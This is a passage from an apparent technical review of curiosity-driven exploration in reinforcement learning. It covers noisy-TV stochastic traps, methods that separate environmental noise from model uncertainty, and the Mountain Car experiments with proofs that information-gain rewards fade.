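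After each step, eFeX fits the connections to its whole history of observations and actions. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which clones the agent passed through and re-estimating the connections from those estimates. It then uses Viterbi decoding to find the single most probable path through the clones. As on the chain, it counts the transitions along that path, computes utilities and plans by value iteration.

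Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on five layouts: a flat grid of 21 × 21 cells, a three-dimensional grid, four rooms joined by corridors, and two kinds of maze. Cells outnumbered distinct observations ten to one, so the flat grid's 441 cells shared only about 44 colors. The agent returned to a home corner every 100 steps. The researchers scored each learned map by how reliably the agent's inferred position identified its true one. eFeX came close to a perfect score, while an agent that moved at random learned much more slowly and almost stopped improving in the harder layouts.

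In the most demanding test, trying to walk out of a maze sent the agent back to the corner one time in ten. The number of steps a random walk needed grew exponentially with the size of the maze, but for eFeX the growth was closer to linear. In other tests, an action sometimes repeated without the agent being able to tell, which combines real randomness with aliasing. eFeX was slower in these tests but still worked.

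However, a random walk is a weak baseline in a maze. Most other methods can't serve as stronger baselines here because they would treat all cells of one color as a single state. A more informative test would keep the clones but replace information gain with a simple bonus for rarely visited clones. Without that test, the maze results show that deliberate exploration helps, but not that this measure of model uncertainty is the reason.

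The counts are also no longer exact. eFeX treats the most probable path as observed, so if the decoding puts the agent in the wrong gray cell, the count goes to the wrong clone. A transition the agent has never tried may then look familiar. The number of clones only has to be large enough, but the researchers set it at twice the true average, and an agent in a new building wouldn't know that average.

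The approach seems to extend beyond neat color labels. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) trained the same kind of model by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. The model recovered the maps of four grid worlds, even from raw images that never repeated exactly.

### A coin flip that disappears

Aliasing can make a deterministic world look random. For example, suppose an agent can only step clockwise around a ring of four cells colored red, gray, blue and gray. It sees only the color of its current cell, and half of its steps out of gray lead to blue and half lead to red.

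Suppose the agent treats each color as one state. After 100 steps out of gray, its counts are (50, 50), the same as for a coin flip, so it can't distinguish gray from the stochastic trap. According to the first table, it attributes 0.688 nats to environmental risk and expects to learn only 0.005 nats from another try.

A second model has two clones of gray, one that comes after red and leads to blue, and one that comes after blue and leads to red. In this model every step is certain and the environmental risk is zero, though the ring itself hasn't changed. The second model fits the data far better, giving those 100 steps a probability close to 1, compared with (1/2)^100 under the color-only model.

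An agent that seeks disagreement and has only the color-only model would mistake something learnable for noise and stop seeking it out, which is the reverse of falling for a stochastic trap. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep seeking out gray, where there is something to discover, but with the same model it would never find out what.

The agent's forecasts depend on its memory as well as its model. Suppose an experimenter puts the agent in one of the gray cells at random, lets it take a single step and ends the episode. The agent has no earlier cell to remember, so even with a perfect map its forecast is 50% every time. A second step would be fully predictable.

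### Is environmental risk only relative?

The ring illustrates an old objection to the distinction. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty in an engineering model epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none. The label therefore depends partly on the modeler. Similarly, a book from the National Academies Press questions whether users of earthquake hazard analysis need the distinction to make decisions, since it depends on which models the analysts select.

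Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point about learning algorithms. They describe two classes of data points that overlap when the learner measures one feature but separate completely when it measures a second, so the apparent randomness came from a missing measurement. They add that the extra feature lowers environmental risk but raises model uncertainty, because a richer description is harder to fit and needs more data. The same happens in the ring, where splitting gray in two removes the coin flip but leaves each clone with only 50 of the 100 observations.

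The label can even change during a single task. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. Its uncertainty about the right answer may be irreducible given only the conversation so far, but the same uncertainty is reducible until the chatbot decides to stop asking questions.

Young turns the objection into a theorem by proving that no classification can treat model uncertainty both as whatever more training data would remove and as disagreement between candidate models. The two definitions conflict when all the data come from the wrong place, as in Young's test problem in the last section. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are gathered. This splits model uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from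 elsewhere can remove.

In practice, those parts are hard to separate. Take coin C from the first section, which lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and suppose only one observation in a thousand is a toss of it. By Young's bound, at least a quarter of the model uncertainty about coin C remains, on average, after 780 observations. An agent wandering at random through a large maze has much the same problem. It could in principle learn about the far corner, but it hardly ever goes there.

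*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that a die roll is random only relative to a model that ignores the microscopic details, but argues that fundamental physics may contain randomness that no richer model could remove. This makes little difference for a robot in a corridor, which will never have access to the microscopic details.

### Why the distinction can still guide action

The distinction can still help an agent decide where to go next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, one of the sharper critiques, favors dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because researchers use them for too many different quantities, but it also shows how to split uncertainty rigorously. Once we fix how to score a forecast, how the learner turns data into forecasts, and how it gathers the data, the uncertainty divides into a part that would disappear with unlimited data and a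 part that would not.

An exploring agent has all three. Its designer chose the score and the learning method, and its own behavior determines the data. This resolves the apparent paradox in the chatbot's uncertainty. Whether that uncertainty can be reduced depends on the actions still available to the chatbot, and deciding to stop asking questions removes one of them.

*Quick and Accurate Affordance Learning* (Scholz, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a relative distinction that works. Its agent is a small simulated vehicle with four jets. Some areas contain obstacles or force fields that push the vehicle sideways, effects the agent can learn. Other areas contain fog, which adds random noise to the vehicle's observed position. An agent that sought areas where its models predicted the widest spread of outcomes was drawn to the fog. Agents that sought disagreement among five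 models concentrated on what they could learn. Exploration was most balanced when the agent used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure that MAX and eFeX also use.

The fog is environmental risk only relative to the vehicle's sensors, since a better position sensor would see through it. But the vehicle had no such sensor and couldn't get one, so ignoring the fog was the right decision. If a designer added one, the right decision might change, and the agent's estimates would change once it had retrained.

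The reply doesn't provide a way for the agent to notice that its own model is too simple. The color-only agent computes a utility of 0.005 nats with no sign that anything is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that most methods assume the right answer is among the hypotheses the learner can express, and they doubt that a learner could practically weigh alternative sets of hypotheses. Spare clones are a partial remedy because they let the agent discover hidden states it wasn't told about, but they can't reveal a cause that leaves no trace in its observations.

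This can matter for safety as well as curiosity. Suppose a step out of the second gray cell, the one after blue, damages the agent. After some experience, the color-only agent forecasts a 50% chance of damage from stepping out of any gray cell. If it refuses to take that chance, it stops at the first gray cell and never returns to blue, although the step from there to blue is safe. An agent that has learned to tell the two gray cells apart can go on to blue and stop there.

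## Agents drawn to random images and random grid cells

The chain experiments did not test an agent whose intrinsic reward is its prediction error, though a stochastic trap should catch this kind of agent most easily. Researchers who work with images had already tested such agents, and they call the trap a "noisy TV". When the agent finds a screen that shows random pictures, it can never predict the next one, so it keeps earning reward for watching and stops exploring.

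### Surprise as a reward

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two intrinsic rewards, prediction error and learning progress, which is the amount by which that error falls as the agent learns. Learning progress should solve the noisy TV problem, because the error on random pictures never falls. But in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and they used prediction error instead.

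Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, explain why noise attracts an agent rewarded for surprise. They define surprise as −ln p, where p is the probability that the agent's dynamics model gave to what happened. With a perfect model, p is 1 and the reward is zero if the outcome is certain, but if the outcome is random, the average reward equals its entropy.

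A screen of 200 pixels that turn black or white at random produces as much surprise as 200 coin flips, about 139 nats per picture, however long the agent watches. By comparison, the surprise of an untried action on the 50-state chain starts at 3.91 nats and soon fades. So even a small patch of noise in an image can produce more surprise than many real discoveries combined.

Despite this flaw, prediction error worked surprisingly well in games. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. They used squared error, which has the same flaw. The better version of their agent scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. They suggest that game designers tend to build games in which finding something new also means making progress.

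The agents learned to avoid dying, although nothing rewarded them for survival. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well, so dying earned them little curiosity reward. This caution is fragile, because the same reward would give an agent a reason to seek out a hazard with an unpredictable aftermath.

Burda and colleagues saw no noisy TV effect in their games, so they built a noisy TV into a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time once they added curiosity.

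They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. This may be because the agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, so once they had stumbled on it, that reward could compete with the TV. The published curves show task success rather than time spent watching the TV, so they measure the distraction only indirectly.

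### Why a remote control defeats the filter

Pathak and colleagues had tried to keep noise out of the prediction error. They describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If the agent predicted pixels, it would stay curious about the leaves indefinitely, because it can't predict where each leaf will be. They instead had the agent predict a short list of features, which they trained on a different problem.

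In that problem, a network is given two consecutive images and has to work out which action the agent took between them. Turning left shifts the walls across the image, so the features need to represent walls. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so representing them doesn't help identify the action. A second network then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its squared error is the agent's reward. In principle, the leaves no longer contribute to the reward.

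The filter can also remove things that matter, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to avoid hazards. Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep whatever can affect the agent, including things it can't control, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. But the vehicle's movement may reveal nothing about the agent's own last action, so the training does little to make the network represent it. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that these features may omit important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect.

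A remote control causes the opposite problem, because the change of picture is the best evidence that the agent switched channels. To detect that change, the features must carry some information about which picture is showing. The next picture is random, so its features are unpredictable and the prediction error stays high. In the maze, the TV slowed both agents with these features and agents whose features came from a fixed random network.

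Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, found the same weakness with a newer learning system. They modified three tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys, by adding noise that the agent's actions triggered. Agents with Pathak and colleagues' reward almost stopped succeeding on all three. The two methods that kept succeeding both relied on ensemble disagreement without multiplying it by a separate novelty bonus. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still lists designing features that withstand such noise as an open problem.

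*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced an alternative to predicting the next state. It uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output for the agent's current image. That output is a fixed function of the image, so the second network's target has no randomness. The second network's error is large for unfamiliar images and falls as the agent sees similar ones.

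This removes the reward for watching a TV that shuffles a few pictures, because each picture soon becomes familiar. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a TV with an endless supply of new images could keep such an agent watching forever. The paper treats the noisy TV as a case of reward hacking, in which the agent maximizes the reward its designer wrote without doing what the designer wanted.

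### Subtracting the predicted noise

In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) kept the prediction error but subtracted an estimate of the part due to noise. Their dynamics model predicts both the next state and the variance around that prediction, which is the expected squared error, so the agent needs one model rather than an ensemble.

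For each pixel, with squared error e² and predicted variance σ², training minimizes the average of:

loss = e²/(2σ²) + (λ/2) × ln σ²

A high predicted variance makes a large error less costly in the first term, but it raises the second term. The network therefore does best to predict high variance only where it expects large errors. The number λ, which the researchers choose, sets the price of predicting a high variance. The agent's reward is then the average over all pixels of:

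reward = e² − η × σ²

The researchers also choose η, which sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. Its effect depends on λ, because the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error divided by λ. For well-learned noise with variance v, the average reward is therefore v × (1 − η/λ), which is zero only if η equals λ.

| Environment | Source of noise | Runs | λ | η | Average reward for well-learned noise |
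|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | A "1" is followed by a random digit | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MiniGrid, four or six rooms | An action scrambles about half of what the agent sees | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | −9v, raised to 0 |
| Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders | An action replaces the game image with a random photograph | 5 | 1 | 2 | −v |
| Bank Heist | The game's own random events | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

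The digits test had no agent. A network received an image of a 0 or a 1 and predicted the next image, which was the same image after a 0 and a random digit from 2 to 9 after a 1. An ordinary network kept making large errors after a 1, so its reward for the random transitions stayed high. The network with the variance output predicted high variance for those transitions, and its rewards for the two kinds of transition became about equal.

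In MiniGrid, Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted how many different states each agent visited. Without the noise, their agent and an ordinary prediction-error agent explored about equally well, and both did better than an agent with no curiosity. With the noise, the prediction-error agent visited far fewer states, while theirs was almost unaffected. In the six-room version, the result depended on choosing λ well, and they had tuned the settings on that environment with and without the noise.

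In Mario and Space Invaders, the agents trained on curiosity alone and were compared by game score. Random network distillation and the features of Pathak and colleagues did better without the TV than the new method, which predicted raw pixels, but the new method outperformed both with the TV. The TV showed photographs from the CIFAR-10 training set, which evidently has enough images for random network distillation to keep earning curiosity rewards from them. A TV with completely random pixels also trapped the other agents, but not the one using the new method.

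These results are shown as learning curves, without a table of final scores, but the differences with the TV on are large. They are harder to interpret because η was twice λ in Mario and Space Invaders, so the formula gives a negative reward for noise even after the network has learned its variance perfectly. An agent with those settings avoids randomness rather than ignoring it. That is useful if the noise is a distraction, but it could keep the agent out of a harmless noisy corridor that leads to something worth finding.

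The trap in Bank Heist is part of the original game. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. An agent with Pathak and colleagues' features learned to go in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new locations. As with the remote control, the agent's own actions triggered both.

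The trapped agent scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. Its coverage of the maze fell sharply as its score rose. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted predicted variance, the agent covered more of the maze but scored fewer points. An agent can therefore score well through the behavior that the test should detect. This is a reason for some caution about their Mario and Space Invaders results, although they think score and coverage rise together in those games.

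### When the variance estimate is untrained

Subtracting variance only works if the variance estimate is accurate, and the agent most needs an accurate estimate in places where the network has no data. Suppose a pixel in an unfamiliar place is always 1, and the network predicts 0.5. The squared error is 0.25, all of it due to missing data. If the network predicts a variance of 0.01, the reward with η = 1 is 0.24, and the agent is encouraged to return. If it predicts a variance of 1, the reward is −0.75, and the agent learns to avoid a place it could easily have learned to predict.

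Overestimating the variance is worse for exploration than underestimating it because the error can persist. The agent leaves the place and collects no more data there that could correct the estimate. Training on data from elsewhere might lower the estimate, but this isn't guaranteed. If the estimate for a noisy place is too low, the agent keeps visiting, and training on the noise it observes there raises the estimate.

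Mavor-Parker and colleagues recognize that variance estimates may become less reliable as the agent enters unfamiliar places. In MiniGrid they replaced negative rewards with zero, and they think that this and some randomness in the agent's choices limited the effect of unreliable estimates. Setting negative rewards to zero removes the agent's reason to avoid an unfamiliar place without giving it a reason to go there.

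The variance output can also be wrong about places the agent does visit, because it learns how large the errors are, whatever their cause. If the first output is slow to learn a predictable transition, the second may learn in the meantime to expect large errors there, and the reward disappears before the agent has finished learning. The method therefore depends on how quickly the two outputs learn relative to each other. A high predicted variance could reflect environmental risk or a model that hasn't learned yet, so it isn't a clean measure of risk for safety purposes.

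### A grid with one random half

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, also subtract something from the prediction error, but they start by asking how much the agent's model improves over all of its training, across everything the agent has visited.

Suppose that after every training step the agent receives credit for any improvement on all the transitions it has seen so far. For a transition visited at time t, the credits up to the end of training at time T are:

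(eₜ − eₜ₊₁) + (eₜ₊₁ − eₜ₊₂) + … + (e_T − e_T₊₁) = eₜ − e_T₊₁

The intermediate errors cancel, leaving the error at the time of the visit minus the error after training. The final error isn't available in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The reward is the current error minus that estimate. The estimate should be near zero for a predictable transition and about as high as the current error for noise, so noise earns almost no reward.

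Both of Schmidhuber's rewards are prediction error minus a floor. If we assume the floor is zero, the reward is the prediction error itself. If we use the error right after one training step as the floor, the reward is the improvement from that step.

The test took place on a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell showed the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the left half always kept the same pattern, while cells in the right half showed a new one on every visit, with each pixel equally likely to be black or white. The agent started in the right half, next to the boundary. It could move up, down, left or right, and its movements were never random.

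Bhaskara and Wang measured the network's prediction error on the 450 predictable cells. For each cell, they took the square root of the sum of the 200 squared pixel errors, then averaged the results across cells. A perfect network would score 0, and one that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would score √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07. The score doesn't directly measure error on the random cells, where no network can average below 7.07.

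The table shows each method's mean score over five runs after 35,000 steps. Dividing a score by √200 gives the typical error per pixel.

| Intrinsic reward | Score (lower is better) | Typical error per pixel | Time in the predictable half, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true floor, given in advance | 1.736 | 0.12 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, with a neural network as critic | 1.858 | 0.13 | 70.9% |
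| Curiosity-Critic, with a look-up table as critic | 1.912 | 0.14 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation on cell coordinates | 2.220 | 0.16 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 0.17 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.939 | 0.21 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.588 | 0.40 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on pixels | 6.842 | 0.48 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | 0.50 | about 0% |

The prediction-error agent is the clearest demonstration of a stochastic trap so far. By step 15,000 it had almost stopped visiting the predictable half, and its final predictions for that half were no better than those of a network that always outputs 0.5.

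Random network distillation did well with coordinates as input, because there were only 900 of them to become familiar with, and badly with pixels, because the random half showed a new image at every visit. Designers can remove the trap by choosing the right input, but only if they know in advance which part of the agent's experience is noise.

Curiosity-Critic with the neural critic also learned fastest. Its score fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation on coordinates and 34,400 for one-step improvement. The look-up table version took 25,300 steps because it had to learn each cell's floor separately, while the neural critic could apply what it learned in one cell to others in the same row or column.

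### Why one-step improvement lost to random moves

Oddly, a reward designed to avoid noise did worse than no reward. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single training step gives a very noisy estimate of the floor, which can produce false rewards in random cells. But simple arithmetic suggests that the false reward isn't only due to chance.

In a simple example, the prediction for one pixel starts at 0.5, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards the value just seen. If the pixel is always 1, the first step reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.45, which gives a reward of 0.05. The reward falls to about 0.02 by the tenth visit and about 0.002 by the thirtieth.

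Now suppose the pixel is random and turns out to be 1. The first step again reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.45, because the agent measures its improvement on the same outcome it has just trained on. On the next visit the pixel may be 0, and the network improves on that outcome by undoing its earlier learning. The average reward per visit stays at 0.05 indefinitely. The agent would measure its progress accurately if it tested the new prediction on a fresh outcome, where the average improvement would be zero.

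For this simple learner, the one-step reward is always a tenth of the prediction error, so the trap would be just as bad. The real agent did much better, scoring 2.939 rather than 7.114. The training algorithm, Adam, may explain this. It averages recent gradients, the directions in which it adjusts the network. In random cells these gradients tend to cancel out, which makes the false improvements smaller. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) uses a related idea deliberately, estimating learning progress from how each new gradient interacts with the average of earlier ones.

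Random moves were also unusually effective here. The grid has no walls, and the predictable half begins one step from the start, so an agent moving at random will spend plenty of time there. Bhaskara and Wang note that random moves would do far worse in a maze. The gap between the random and one-step agents is also somewhat uncertain, because each had only five runs and their ranges overlapped. Scores ranged from 2.027 to 3.080 for the random agent and from 2.393 to 3.422 for the one-step agent.

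### What the critic learns

The visit-count agent's poor score is harder to explain. Its reward shrinks with each visit to a cell, so it spread its time widely. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor score to the time it spent on random cells. But late in training it spent more time in the predictable half than the random agent did, and its score was still more than twice as high. Likewise, the agent with the look-up table spent no more time in the predictable half than the one-step agent, but scored much better.

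Time in the right half is evidently not enough. The network trained only on the cell it was visiting and never revisited old data, so a long stretch elsewhere could overwrite what it had learned, and the order of visits may matter too. The two halves also shared the inputs that encode the row, so training on a random cell could disturb predictions for predictable cells in the same row. Bhaskara and Wang didn't separate these effects from the effect of curiosity, and doing so would help show why their method works.

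They also report that the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true floor by step 400, long before the main network had learned the predictable cells. They take this as evidence that the critic learns the noise early, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that still guesses one half everywhere has an error of 7.07 in every cell. A critic could therefore be right about the random half without distinguishing noise from what the main network had not yet learned. In fact, the critic's estimate for the predictable cells also rose during roughly the first 500 steps and fell only as the main network improved.

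The variance output has much the same difficulty. Both methods learn from the errors that remain after some training, and early on those errors include whatever the network hasn't learned yet. The critic corrects a floor that is too low because the agent keeps returning and supplying data, but a floor that is too high removes the agent's reward for returning. Random moves, which made up 30% of the agent's steps, still bring it back on an open grid, but they might not in a large building.

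Bhaskara and Wang compared only rewards that need a single model, which left out ensemble disagreement. Their results therefore don't show whether a critic is better than an ensemble, although a critic takes less compute to run. They also haven't tested the critic on camera images or robots.

### Penalizing noise on purpose

The critic is designed to give zero reward for noise. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) instead presents PRIME, a method meant to make the agent avoid noise. PRIME gives a bonus for novelty and subtracts a penalty for variance in what follows an action. The bonus is based on visit counts and fades as they grow, but the penalty doesn't fade. Once the agent knows an area well, it should therefore choose the actions with the most predictable results.

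PRIME also reduces the penalty, often to zero, if the next few steps are likely to lead somewhere new. This addresses the noisy corridor, which an agent with a fixed penalty might never go through. But PRIME can look past the noise only as far as its short forecast reaches, much like the five-step search on the chain.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME with the same settings in two 10 × 10 grids, one where the agent could catch butterflies that moved at random and one where it had to find the exit of a fixed maze. PRIME caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for random moves and 1.72 for an agent that sought ensemble disagreement. In the maze, PRIME found the exit in 79% of episodes during its best stretch, while the disagreement agent reached 100%.

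Random network distillation, which has no penalty for noise, caught 3.26 butterflies and also reached 100% in the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar had expected it to do well because the noise in these grids is nearly the same everywhere. This uniformity makes the butterflies a poor trap. PRIME's visit counts also included only what the agent could control and the number of butterflies left, so the butterflies' random positions never counted as new. An agent that correctly ignored the butterflies as noise would catch few of them, so a low catch rate doesn't mean that noise misled the agent.

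The penalty makes PRIME averse to environmental risk, but not to hazards. If a PRIME agent knew two actions equally well, it would prefer one that always breaks its arm to playing a harmless slot machine, because the slot machine's outcomes are random.

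## Mountain Car with uneven noise, and proofs about which rewards fade

Caron and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute ran the same driving task twice, once with equal noise everywhere and once with noise that varied by location. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a reward for information gain fades to zero as the agent learns.

### A car that has to build up speed

Mountain Car is a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. The reward gives the agent almost no guidance. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) describes it as a small penalty at every step until the car reaches the top.

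The car's state consists of its position and speed. Caron and colleagues added noise to each transition:

s′ = f(s, a) + ε

Here f is the car's ordinary physics, and ε is normally distributed random error with mean zero and variance σ². The uniform version uses the same σ² in every state, while the uneven version uses a larger σ² at high speeds and near the valley floor to imitate erratic handling and rough ground. A car rocking in a valley is usually fastest at the bottom, so the two sources of noise tend to coincide.

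### Why uneven noise misleads an entropy reward

Suppose the agent knows σ² but is unsure about f in some state, and its uncertainty about f there has variance τ². Its forecast of the next state then has variance σ² + τ². For bell curves, the entropy of the forecast and the expected information gain are:

entropy = ½ ln [2πe(σ² + τ²)]

information gain = ½ ln (1 + τ²/σ²)

The information gain is the entropy of the forecast minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew f. The table gives both for some invented values. A familiar place has 100 observations, which reduce τ² to a hundredth of σ².

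| Place | σ² | τ² | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, quiet | 1 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 0.005 |
| Familiar, noisy | 9 | 0.09 | 2.52 | 0.005 |
| Unfamiliar, quiet | 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 0.347 |
| Unfamiliar, noisy | 9 | 1 | 2.57 | 0.053 |

When the noise variance σ² is the same everywhere, the rewards for entropy and information gain differ only by a constant, so they rank all places the same way, with unfamiliar places above familiar ones. When the noise is uneven, an agent rewarded for entropy prefers a noisy place it knows well (2.52) to a quiet one it has hardly seen (1.77), while an agent rewarded for information gain still prefers the unfamiliar place.

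Experiments with uniform noise are consistent with this. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* reports a different noisy Mountain Car, in which the researchers appended meaningless random numbers to the car's observations. This noise doesn't depend on the car's position, and only agents with an intrinsic reward based on prediction error solved the task.

The last row of the table shows a side effect of seeking information. When the agent is equally unsure about f in two places, it learns less from an observation in the noisier one, because that observation measures f less accurately. An information-seeking agent will therefore tend to put off learning about noisy places. That could be a handicap in Mountain Car, where the car needs high speed to climb the hill.

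### Three rewards under random driving

Before giving the car any goal, Caron and colleagues let it act at random. They retrained an ensemble of dynamics models every 64 steps and recorded three possible intrinsic rewards each time.

Information gain, computed as the ensemble's disagreement, fell towards zero along almost the same curve in both versions of the task. Prediction error and entropy leveled off at higher values. Entropy was consistently higher with uneven noise, and the extra entropy came from noise the agent could never learn to predict. Prediction error differed between the versions for about the first 50 retrainings and then settled at similar levels.

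The formula helps explain why the information gain curves match. After n observations of one place, τ² is about σ²/n, so the noise cancels out and the gain is ½ ln(1 + 1/n), or roughly 1/(2n). The gain from a fair coin shrinks at the same rate.

However, a random driver visits less than 40% of the state space in 1,000 steps and probably spends most of its time low in the valley. The curves therefore show mainly that the predictions of an ensemble's members can converge in a noisy region with plenty of data, but not how their disagreement there would compare with their disagreement on an unfamiliar slope.

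### When information gain must fade

The proof concerns the agent's beliefs about θ, which stands for everything it doesn't know about the dynamics. In this case, θ consists of the function f and the noise variance σ². If Dₙ is the record of the agent's first n transitions, the information gain from the next one is the drop in the entropy of those beliefs:

IG = H[p(θ | Dₙ)] − H[p(θ | Dₙ, s′)]

The consistency result of Caron and colleagues has the following form:

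if p(θ is farther than δ from the truth | Dₙ) → 0 for every δ > 0, then IG → 0 as n → ∞

Once the agent's beliefs concentrate on the true dynamics, another transition can hardly change them, so the intrinsic reward eventually stops distorting the task. The agent's estimates of long-run reward, including the exploration bonus, converge to the values they would have for the task alone.

Most of the difficulty lies in whether the agent's beliefs concentrate on the truth. The proof relies on a 1965 theorem by Lorraine Schwartz for conditions under which they do. Most importantly, the true dynamics must lie within the prior's support, which means that the agent's initial beliefs must give some probability to models arbitrarily close to the truth. For example, an agent that considers only straight lines can never learn that the true relationship is a curve. The data must also distinguish the truth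 from the alternatives, with a probability of error that shrinks exponentially as the data grow. An agent that never goes near the hilltop doesn't collect the data it needs to do this for the dynamics there.

The proof also assumes that σ² is the same everywhere. The uneven Mountain Car breaks this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover the experiment's most interesting case. A similar result for uneven noise seems plausible if the agent's models can represent how the noise varies.

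One step of the proof also needs more work. It treats the agent's final belief as a single point and subtracts that point's entropy from itself to get zero. But for a continuous quantity, the entropy goes to minus infinity as the belief shrinks to a point, and subtracting minus infinity from itself is undefined. The conclusion does hold in simple cases. For a single unknown number, both entropies fall without limit, but their difference is ½ ln(1 + 1/n), which goes to zero.

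### What can fail with neural ensembles

A neural ensemble only approximates the beliefs in the theorem. Its networks can all converge on the same wrong forecast, or keep disagreeing about familiar outcomes, as they may have in the trap on the 50-state chain.

Even with exact beliefs, the theorem establishes only that knowing the dynamics makes the gain vanish. The gain can also nearly vanish while the agent's model is wrong, as it did for the agent that saw only colors in the ring of four cells. A faded exploration reward therefore doesn't prove that an area is safe to enter.

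Uneven noise adds another difficulty, because each network has to learn both the average outcome and how the noise varies. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* reports that the usual way of training such networks, maximizing the probability they give to the data, can leave them with very poor estimates that further training doesn't correct.

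Wang, Chen and Murphy, in *Model-based Policy Optimization under Approximate Bayesian Inference*, found a similar gap between theory and practice in posterior sampling, where the agent draws one model from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. The method's guarantees require exact beliefs, and it can be suboptimal when the beliefs are approximate.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a learning progress reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. It defines learning progress as the average log error of the agent's models before they see some data, minus the log error of the fitted model. The theorem relates two rewards to each other, not a reward to the truth. One of its conditions is that a model's fit to the data depends only on its overall squared error. This excludes models of uneven noise, which have to weight errors more heavily where there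 is less noise.

### How fast it fades

For one kind of model, Caron and colleagues also give a rate. The model is a Gaussian process, which represents beliefs as a probability distribution over smooth functions. If its assumptions about smoothness match the true dynamics, they state that the information gain shrinks in proportion to:

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

Here d is the number of state and action inputs, and α measures how smooth f is, roughly how many times it is differentiable. Halving the gain takes 2^(2 + d/α) times as much data. Mountain Car has three inputs, so this factor is 32 if α is 1 and 8 if α is 3.

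Another of their tasks uses a simulated robot ant with 27 state features and 8 joint controls, or 35 inputs in total. The factor is then about 13,000 if α is 3 and 137 billion if α is 1. The guarantee therefore helps little in practice for a robot with many joints, unless its dynamics are much simpler than the theorem allows for.

These figures describe the hardest functions of a given smoothness, and they assume that the agent doesn't choose its data. Caron and colleagues cite cases where choosing the data speeds up learning. The rate may also understate how fast information gain shrinks, because it comes from how quickly beliefs approach the truth. For a single unknown number, the width of the agent's belief shrinks as 1/√n, while the information gain shrinks as 1/n.

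### Reaching the hilltop

Caron and colleagues then tested whether the choice of reward helped the car reach the top. They added either entropy or information gain to the task's reward and gave each agent 1,000 steps, with 20 runs in each setting. All agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected.

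The agents without planning received the bonus for transitions they had already experienced. The agents with planning used the ensemble to simulate ten possible futures of 100 steps each. They computed the bonus at every simulated step and trained on these futures, which let them prepare for places they had never visited.

With planning, the information-gain agent solved the task in 18 of 20 runs under uneven noise and 17 of 20 under uniform noise. The entropy agent solved it in 8 and 10 runs, respectively. Under uniform noise, the average scores were −425 for information gain and −842 for entropy, where a failed run scores −1,000. If each step subtracts one point, these successful runs took about 323 steps on average with information gain and 685 with entropy.

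Under uniform noise, the car never reached the top without planning, whichever reward the agent used. Separating environmental risk from model uncertainty therefore made no difference to the score until the agent could also plan. When the agent planned with entropy, which mixes the two, the car reached the top in half the runs.

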